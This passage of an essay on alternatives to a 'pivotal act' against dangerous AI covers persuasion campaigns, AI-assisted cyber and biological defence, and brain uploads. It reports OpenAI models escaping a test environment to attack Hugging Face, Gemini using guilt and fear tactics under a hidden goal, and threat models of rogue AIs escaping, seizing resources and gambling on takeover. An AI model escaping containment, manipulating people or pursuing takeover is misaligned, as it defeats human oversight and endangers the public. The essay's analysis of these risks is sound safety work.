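Yudkowsky rejected a similar idea in 2022. He thought that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments about everything would be cool but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

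A government can close the laboratory once its officials are convinced, even if the developer disagrees. But the officials must conclude that AI development should stop, rather than that their own country should build it first. They must then pass a law, and other governments must do the same before trailing developers catch up, perhaps in about half a year. A demonstration could even encourage a race, because it is easier to see that a technology is powerful than that nobody can control it.

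The reply is therefore much stronger if the persuasion starts years before anyone has AGI. MIRI now takes this approach. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, urges people in AI policy to speak openly about the danger, because listeners take it more seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious threat.

A commenter on Critch's post argues for preparing in advance, because a shock can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser. Someone who already knew the drug regulators and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready when Covid-19 arrived would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. By the same logic, campaigners should have draft laws and trained inspectors ready before a demonstration makes politicians want them.

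Critics challenged Critch with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. They asked why a demonstration would lead governments to stop dangerous AI together when governments had not banned this research. The United States has since restricted it. But according to Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, this took 13 years and an executive order from Donald Trump, and Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. The critics were right to doubt that many governments would act quickly, though too pessimistic about whether any would act.

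### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The most dramatic demonstration so far happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people called the incident a "warning shot". Gold (2026) found in *What went wrong* that AI agents were not covered by anything like the strict rules biologists must follow to prevent leaks of dangerous viruses.

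Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. One expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* asked what more evidence of catastrophic risk anyone needed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" because the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them. For the test, OpenAI had also made them less likely to refuse hacking requests. Sceptics can raise similar doubts about any staged demonstration, since whoever stages it chooses the conditions. An AI that shut down a hospital would be harder to dismiss, but nobody should want to persuade people that way.

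The first political response was mild. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, reported that the White House was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, demanded mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to the Hindustan Times article *The machine that picked its own lock*. At the end of August, the Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* welcomed a government measure meant to respond to such breaches, but complained that the overall policy was still to keep going at full speed.

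In the autumn, technology executives signed an accord at the White House that was only "morally binding", as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put it in *AI #188*. A week later, his *AI #189* described a new government taskforce on AI, a continuing shift of opinion towards safety, and a campaign of personal attacks on safety groups. The escape in July probably contributed to all this. But by then the heads of several AI companies were also asking for a slower pace, and nobody has separated the effect of the escape from that of their warnings.

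In an earlier case, in mid-2026, the American government had Anthropic's model Fable taken down at 90 minutes' notice. A demonstration by Amazon seems to have played a part. The order rested on a misunderstanding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #175*, and the model was back within a few weeks. The case counts against the idea that governments are always too slow to stop a careless developer, but it involved only one model from one American company. Officials who act that quickly also have little time to check whether they have understood the demonstration.

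### How well AI persuades

Instead of relying on demonstrations, a group could use AI to argue with the public directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

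| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The coaching tool let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

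The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 90 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was wrong.

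This makes it less likely that AI will improve public debate simply by joining it. An AI can correct mistakes if its developers want it to. *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, found that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. But a truthful AI that argued for safety would have no obvious advantage over an equally capable one that argued against it with false claims. If a company used AI to campaign against its competitors, those competitors could soon respond with their own AI.

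Persuasion can also change what people do. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither ChatGPT nor a human adviser changed how much people would give to charity from a possible £97 lottery prize. Perhaps the results differ because the fundraisers were all encouraging people to donate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports something similar for politics, where a model persuaded people when researchers told it to argue for a side, but its unprompted political leaning had no detectable effect.

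The effects of persuasion fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A campaign would have to repeat itself or reach people shortly before a decision.

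### Why secret campaigns look weak

A company with a popular chatbot might try something less visible than the mass media campaigns that Critch describes, and have the chatbot slip its arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this approach. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

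- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The secret arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point in eight weeks, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer scale, the gap was smaller but still more than tenfold (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36). Some of the 21-point shift would presumably fade, as in the other experiments.

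A one-point shift in opinion could decide a very close referendum, but it would not be enough to make a hostile parliament shut down a company, and a campaign in one country would not affect laboratories in another. The secret chatbot could also only influence people when its subject came up, and few people regularly ask a chatbot about licensing large training runs. A company that wanted a law passed would do better to ask a few hundred legislators for one open conversation each.

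A campaign also seems to gain little by hiding its use of AI. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by AI. The arguments moved support by nearly 10 points, whether the researchers attributed them to an AI, to a human expert or to nobody. A campaign might still fear a backlash, since *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain penalise campaigns both for trying to persuade them and for using AI. But the backlash would surely be worse if a campaign hid its use of AI and was found out.

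Velez and colleagues tested only a chatbot, but a company could instead use fake social media accounts or advertisements. These have not done well either. Sponsors, mostly Republican, spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026, but Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

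The main difficulty is getting anyone's attention. One firm sent over 3 million AI campaign texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each text went to a different voter, about 1.2% replied. Even if every conversation worked as well as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average shift among all recipients would be only 0.15 points, falling to 0.02 some months later.

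This evidence inevitably leaves out secret campaigns that nobody noticed, which would be the most successful ones. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* warn that some interference in the midterms may not have come to light. A much more capable AI might also find better ways to hold people's attention. But such an AI would need the detailed understanding of human psychology that Yudkowsky warns against. Its operators would also have to talk to it, and it could use the same skills on them.

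### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) writes that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Some philosophers define manipulation more broadly. For Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards, for example by stirring up a fear the manipulator thinks is unjustified. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

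Suppose a company believes that a rival is about to lose control of its AI, and wants parliament to close the rival's data centre. If the company publishes its evidence under its own name and answers questions, it is not manipulating anyone on any of these accounts. The evidence may frighten people, but the company thinks the fear is justified.

Suppose the company shows parliament three tests the rival's AI failed and leaves out a hundred it passed. Every statement is true, but on Noggle's account this is still manipulation if the company knows the full record would rightly make legislators less afraid. In a public hearing the rival could supply the missing tests, so selective evidence does less harm there than in a private chat. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) makes a similar point about personalised AI messages, which journalists and watchdogs can't expose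 because only the recipient sees them.

The company might instead pay for hundreds of accounts that look like worried citizens. Even if their arguments were sound, readers wouldn't know to allow for the company's interest in the outcome, and they would take the number of accounts as a sign of public opinion. This has already happened in AI policy. Tadepalli cites an investigation that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Faking a recording of the rival's AI escaping would be worse, and if the fake were discovered, people would be slower to believe a genuine warning.

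A company that wants to persuade honestly must also check what its AI writes. Google DeepMind studied this with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*. When researchers told the Gemini model to manipulate people, it used tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear in 30.3% of its replies. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, it still used them in 8.8%.

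Manipulation differs from coercion because it contains no threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether refusing would leave people worse off than they would normally expect to be. A demonstration can become a threat. A laboratory that disables a model power grid on its own test network gives officials evidence, but if it adds that the real grid will fail unless they close its competitors, it is threatening them. Officials might suspect a threat even if the laboratory never made one, since it would have the means to attack the grid. That is a good reason to let a public body such as AISI run the demonstration.

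If parliament then orders the rival to close, the order is coercive no matter how the company won the argument. But parliament has a right to make that decision only if the decision is its own. If the company used a faked recording to get the order, it has in effect closed the rival itself.

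## Strengthening the world's defences against dangerous AI

A law that closes one company's data centre doesn't stop a project in a country without such a law. Another approach is to let rival projects continue and make the world harder to attack, so that a rogue AI (one that has escaped human control) could do less harm. Critch has called this goal an "AI immune system". It takes much less force than the proposals above, but the defences have to work against every dangerous AI for as long as people keep building them.

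### What defenders would protect

To threaten humanity, a rogue AI that has copied itself onto a few rented servers would need money, more computers, people or machines to do physical work for it, and probably a weapon.

The easiest way for a rogue AI to get computers is to break into them. Defenders would therefore use AI to find and repair flaws in the world's software before a rogue AI could exploit them.

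An engineered disease is an obvious weapon for a dangerous AI, because a germ spreads by itself and an AI can't catch it. Companies that make DNA to order can check who wants it and why. Laboratories can test sewage for unfamiliar germs, and building owners can install filters and ultraviolet lamps that work against germs of any kind.

Developers can watch their own models for attempts to escape, and cloud companies can look for customers who hide their identities. Once they find a rogue AI, they can shut down its servers and freeze its accounts. This is easiest while the AI is weak, and the first rogue AIs may well be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down might gamble on a takeover even with poor odds.

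Defenders can also let aligned AIs use up the "free energy" that Christiano describes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which would leave fewer resources for a new, dangerous AI to take. Ordinary business would do much of this without any plan. But most of those aligned AIs would probably be copies of a few models, so a hidden fault in one model could turn a large share of the defending AIs into attackers.

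These measures require very different levels of AI capability. Air filters need no AI, and today's models can already find software flaws. Holding off a superintelligence might take another superintelligence, which somebody would first have to align.

### The case for defence

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. He hoped that cautious developers would together remain strong enough to contain careless ones. The cautious developers would hold back each AI until they were confident it was safe, then quickly put it to work on security holes, alignment research and monitoring. With safe AIs in wide use, a rogue AI of similar ability would find it harder to make money or win allies.

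Karnofsky didn't expect defence to be enough in every case. If it was failing, he thought governments might have to suppress dangerous projects with cyberattacks or threats of military force. He also warned that developers would find it easy to believe that their own AI was safer than everyone else's and that they should therefore go ahead.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic. In 2023 he called for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that protect people and favouring those that don't put anyone in charge of everyone else. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which superhuman AI leads by 2030 either to something like utopia or to annihilation. In the bad ending, the AI kills people with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the scenario gives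 the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that a world able to make such weapons should also be able to detect germs in the air and filter them out.

This is a good criticism of the scenario, but after someone invents the filters, people still have to install them in millions of buildings. Better AI speeds up the invention much more than the installation.

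The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy prefers the phrase "AI defense system" to "pivotal act", which she thinks involves too many assumptions and leads to unproductive political arguments. She shares many of Yudkowsky's doubts about current alignment methods, and thinks solving alignment means being able to build an aligned AI capable enough to use in such a system. She leaves the system's form open, so despite its gentler name, it could be one that disables rival projects.

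### Byrnes's four reasons for doubt

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Steven Byrnes, 2022) is the best-known case against relying on defence. It gives four reasons why powerful, well-behaved AGIs might fail to protect people from a bad one.

He first argues that attack may be easier than defence. A rogue AI can choose when, where and how to attack, and a defender has to be ready for every possibility. The size of this advantage depends on the weapon, and software now provides some evidence about it.

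Byrnes also expects that people won't trust the good AGIs enough to give them the access they need. To protect a power grid at machine speed, an AI needs permission to change the grid's controls without waiting for an engineer. The grid's owners would be sensible to refuse as long as nobody can confirm that the AI is aligned, but a rogue AI can attack without their permission.

Careful developers also face what researchers call an alignment tax, the extra expense, delay or lost capability of building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked why a leading safe project couldn't protect everyone by distributing vaccines, deterring attackers and helping people to cooperate. The commenter later conceded that offence often has the advantage and that the alignment tax might let careless projects overtake the safe one, and no longer endorses the original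 comment.

Byrnes's last reason is that some bad AGIs may be impossible to beat once they exist, so defenders would have to prevent people from building them. If he is right, defenders would still need the treaties, threats and sabotage that defence was supposed to replace.

He thinks better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. That leaves extreme measures: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, handing the defence to friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a disaster. He considers all of them unlikely to happen.

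The argument is strongest if the dangerous AI can outthink everyone from the start. Against a weaker one, trust and resources depend partly on choices that governments and companies can make in advance. For example, a power company could decide now which controls a defensive AI may change in an emergency, and practise handing them over.

### Thirty-eight thousand possible flaws

The largest public attempt at AI-assisted defence is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026), the company gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others access to the model so that they could repair critical software before attackers had comparable AI. One flaw the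 model found was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a bank's website is genuine. The developers have since repaired it.

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public ledger of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

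| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in a released version | 629 |

Critics cite a lower number of fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 217 flaws that the ledger marks as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. The count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the result a staggering failure. It notes that between early September and early November, Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by nearly 12,000, while the number marked as fixed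 rose by only 15.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, reconciles the two figures. Maintainers have released repairs for 629 flaws, but the ledger lists only 217 of them as "fixed". The higher figure is the better measure of repair, though it omits whatever Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fix in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out, and Anthropic sells the AI.

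Even on the more generous count, repairs are falling behind. Openwall (2026) recorded the same dashboard on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97. Over the next 164 days, reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and repairs by about three, so the backlog tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

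Some of those reports describe nothing that needs fixing, and much of the maintainers' work is checking which ones do. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 that he published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine awaited assessment. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, and users then have to install the new version, which may never happen on old factory or hospital equipment.

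An attacker can skip nearly all of this. It needs only one real flaw and a way to use it, and can discard false alarms without burdening anyone else. A published fix can also help the attacker, since comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small project that does this, and maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. But the checkers then become the bottleneck, as Anthropic says they are in its own project. Money would help with both checking and repair. The Institute for Progress (IFP) treats open-source security as a market failure and proposes a large programme of AI-assisted patching. Thousands of companies depend on the same free code, and each would rather somebody else paid to look after it.

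VulnCheck counted 93,450 entries added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities between 1 January and 9 November 2026. It credits Anthropic with 442 of them, about 0.5%, and knows of only two of those that attackers have used. That is reassuring about criminals, who usually need only one way in and often have easier ones than a new flaw, but it is weak evidence about a rogue AI that could try thousands of flaws at once.

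### A hardened network falls for $168

In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that experts had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand every model released that year. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for an attacker to discover.

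The network had separate sections for the company's offices, its administrators and its research. Each model started without passwords on a computer with standard hacking tools, and had to take control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

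| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection software but no people or AIs defending it. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur therefore distinguishes the result from a full break-in. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Real companies have more to attack, but also more people who might notice an attack.

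None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A network that was safe from one model had no defence against a newer one, and such brief protection is a poor result for five months' work. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models may reach similar ability in 2027. Anyone could then run one without safeguards. The article also reports official British advice to repair flaws within hours, which is hard to follow when a serious repair takes two weeks.

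The low price helps defenders too. For $168 a company could have the same model attack a copy of its network every month and report what it found. But a simple calculation shows that the company would have to repair nearly everything the model reported.

Suppose a barrier has 50 flaws, any one of which would let an attacking AI through. Defenders repair each flaw with probability f, and the AI finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.5. If the flaws are independent, the AI gets through with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5(1 − f))⁵⁰.

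| Chance that defenders repair a given flaw | Attacker passes one barrier | Attacker passes three barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 92% | 79% |
| 99% | 22% | 1% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Raising the share of flaws fixed from half to nine-tenths hardly hinders the attacker, and most of the benefit comes from fixing the last tenth. Extra barriers then multiply that benefit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* likewise argues that defenders can't rely on patching faster than attackers can strike, and should put stronger boundaries inside their systems. In practice the barriers often run the same software, so a single flaw may let an attacker through all three, and the figures in the last column are too optimistic.

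The long-run outlook is better. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier imagines programmers using AI to find and fix flaws in new software before they release it, which would favour defenders. Old software and slow updates are the harder problem. Defenders may therefore win eventually but still lose badly in the next few years, when Yudkowsky expects the careless developer to arrive.

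### Diseases, drones and power stations

Biology looks worse for defenders in one respect. Copying a finished software patch costs almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be manufactured and injected into billions of people. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began its vaccination campaign that December. If infections doubled every three days, one case would become 8.6 billion in 99 days, more than the world's population. A real epidemic would slow down as it ran out of people to infect, but even a vaccine within 100 days, the goal that an international coalition set in 2021, would come too late for most people.

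Protection that works before anyone has identified the germ is therefore more valuable. If each infected person would infect R others, an epidemic shrinks once precautions block more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. This threshold is two-thirds for R = 3 and 90% for R = 10. Filters, masks and ultraviolet lamps therefore don't have to be perfect, whereas a single software flaw can expose a whole network. But these precautions have to be in place before an outbreak, and an attacker could release several diseases at once.

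Biological attacks also require physical work, while an AI can break into a network remotely. To make a disease, it needs a laboratory, materials, and people or robots to handle them. Suppliers can refuse an order, and the people it hires may become suspicious. These checks would weaken if robots ran more laboratories. They would also do little against an AI that had a government's help.

Physical attacks pose a similar problem. The drones that hit Yandex's data centres did damage in minutes that experts expected to take months or years to repair, and a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. Spare parts and manual controls would shorten a blackout. A rogue AI would also need drones and somewhere to launch them, and it couldn't copy drones as it copies itself. For now, it would need people to run the power stations it depends on, so killing everyone would shut it down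 too. This may not hold for long, since companies are trying to build robots that can do the work.

Attackers have different advantages in software and biology. Software is easy to attack from anywhere, but also easy to repair once somebody knows how. A disease is harder to make, but people would have much less chance to correct a mistake in their defences against it.

### What people could refuse

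Most of these measures are voluntary, and none requires anyone to close a data centre. A maintainer can ignore Anthropic's reports, and a landlord can decline to buy filters. Since October, Anthropic has offered a scanning service to open-source projects that request it.

Owners who refuse repairs endanger other people, because a rogue AI could use one neglected server to attack a thousand others. This gives governments a reason to make repairs compulsory. One precedent is from 2021, when the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. An effective campaign against a rogue AI would probably have to go further and repair or disconnect machines whose owners objected.

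Monitoring is also hard to refuse. A cloud company that checks its customers for signs of a rogue AI has to check all of them, because letting any opt out would defeat the purpose. Checks on who rents ten thousand chips would affect few people, but searching home computers for a small AI would affect nearly everyone and come close to the surveillance that Bostrom describes.

Stopping a rogue AI may require breaking into somebody else's computers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an aligned AI would answer to people and companies that have to obey the law, so it might not be allowed to stop the rogue one. A court could authorise the break-in within its own country. If the computers were abroad, a government that went ahead without permission would be carrying out the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

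These tools can also be used for attacks. Mythos Preview can write attacks for the flaws it finds, and a company that hires GPT-6.2 Astra to test its own network could use it on a competitor's. Anthropic's list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, so the public ledger shows only a coded fingerprint of each flaw until the secrecy period ends. Anthropic also decided which companies would get Mythos first, and therefore whose products would be safer. The choice of Microsoft and the Linux Foundation is easy to defend because billions of people use their software, but neither those people nor the customers of companies left off the list had a say in it.

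## Speeding up alignment research with uploaded humans or AI researchers

Defenders would have less to worry about if developers knew how to align even very powerful AIs. Some proposals try to finish alignment research before anyone builds a dangerous AI, either by copying human researchers into computers or by having AIs do the research. This doesn't initially stop rival developers, so the group doing the research has to hope it finishes before one of them builds a dangerous AI.

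### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

In a hypothetical example on Arbital, a limited AI can build molecular machines but is not allowed to model human minds in much detail. Its operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They use it to upload fifty researchers, which means making working computer copies of their brains. The copies think 10,000 times as fast as the originals.

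In one calendar year, each upload would live through 10,000 years, for a total of 500,000 researcher-years. A thousand years would pass for them in about 37 days. If the first developer of AGI has a lead of about half a year, as the gap between open-weight and closed models suggests, each upload would have 5,000 years to work before other developers caught up.

In one calendar year, the uploads could spend subjective centuries building on one another's finished work, or take decades to check an answer. Half a million ordinary researchers couldn't, though they could also supply 500,000 researcher-years in that time. Arbital counts the uploading as pivotal for this reason, even though the uploads might still fail to solve alignment.

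The speed would help much less with experiments. If training an AI took a week, the uploads would experience the wait as 192 years. The proposal therefore works best if researchers can solve alignment mostly by thinking, which is closer to how MIRI used to approach the problem than to how AI companies approach it now.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested a more ambitious version in a comment on a post by Critch. An AGI would help build thousands of very fast copies of the best human thinkers. These copies would watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally before any project became dangerous. Bensinger offers this as a more precise alternative to destroying everyone's chips, and it is, but intervening in a project whose owners object is still sabotage.

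### From a simulated fly to a human brain

Nobody can yet emulate even an insect's brain faithfully. An emulation has to reproduce what happens inside the brain as well as the behaviour that results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

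To emulate a brain, scientists need to know how its neurons are connected and how they behave. Scientists have complete wiring maps for a tiny worm and the fruit fly. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

Mapping brains is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Max Schons, who co-wrote the report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could map a whole mouse brain for $100 million. At that rate, about $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion.

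In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body as it walked and groomed itself. The copy had 139,255 neurons but could not form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). An uploaded human researcher with the same limitation would make little progress on alignment.

Schons describes the closest thing to a human emulation, a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China. It had 86 billion simplified neurons and took about ten hours on 14,000 GPUs to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it would have in a real brain.

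*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, each project costing a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons tentatively dates the first human emulation to the late 2040s but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

### Whether uploads would be fast enough

AGI will almost certainly come before that, so the practical question is how quickly an AGI could help its developers build uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives rough estimates made with Claude's help. Working out how neurons change as they learn would take three to twelve months, partly because neurons grown for experiments need time to mature. Tests on mice would take another two to four months, and so would scanning the first human brain. The total is about six months if everything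 works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

The uploads would therefore start work at about the time the developer's half-year lead ran out, or later. A further difficulty is that Arbital's AI has to perfect the scanner without simulating whole human brains as tests, so the first person it scanned would be the first real test. Known scanning methods destroy the brain.

The uploads would also run much more slowly than Arbital assumes. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and could run at up to about five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next. At 10,000 times normal speed, a step would last ten billionths of a second. Light travels only three metres in that time, so a signal couldn't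 cross the data centre before the step ended.

| Speed | Time available for each step | Experience per upload in half a year | Total for fifty uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal | 20 microseconds | 2.5 years | 125 years |
| 100 times normal | 1 microsecond | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 times normal | 0.01 microseconds | 5,000 years | 250,000 years |

Fifty uploads running at five times normal speed would do about as much work in half a year as 250 ordinary people. If each upload needed 20,000 H100s, at $2 per chip per hour, running all fifty for that half-year would cost nearly $9 billion. Bensinger's plan needs even more hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the world's total stock at the end of 2025 at about 18 million H100 equivalents, enough for only 900 uploads.

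A superintelligence might find a way to run a human mind without simulating each neuron. But somebody would first have to align the superintelligence, which is the problem the uploads are supposed to solve.

It is also unclear whether anyone should trust the uploads. Ordinary drugs and lost sleep can change how people learn and feel, so small copying errors could do the same. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". Johannes C. Mayer, who regards uploading as a possible pivotal act, says there are fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading. He adds that a single upload running far faster than everyone else would be very lonely.

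The uploads would also have reason to worry about their operators, who could pause, copy or edit them without asking. A volunteer might consent to the scan but could hardly foresee everything that would happen in the next 5,000 years.

### Danger on the way to an upload

People who can build uploads can probably build dangerous AI already. If they need an AGI to build the uploads, somebody could scale that AGI up. Otherwise, their research on the brain might show them, or someone else, how to build one. Arbital's list of catastrophes includes a detailed brain scan that reveals how the cortex works and quickly leads to an unaligned AI based on it.

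*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this objection. Researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole person. AI developers can use whatever makes those parts intelligent without copying the rest of the brain, including whatever makes a person care about others. Solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would therefore be harmful, even though solving all of it would help a great deal. Filling the gaps with machine learning adds to the harm because it makes the finished mind less human, and the main reason to trust an upload is that it copies someone people already trust.

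This was a stronger objection when AI progress seemed likely to stall without new ideas from neuroscience. Companies now improve their models quickly without such ideas, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The larger problem is that the money probably would not bring uploads forward enough to matter either.

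### Making people more intelligent

Human enhancement is the slower, biological way to get better researchers, and it doesn't need an AI. To be pivotal by Arbital's standard, it would have to produce people clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people.

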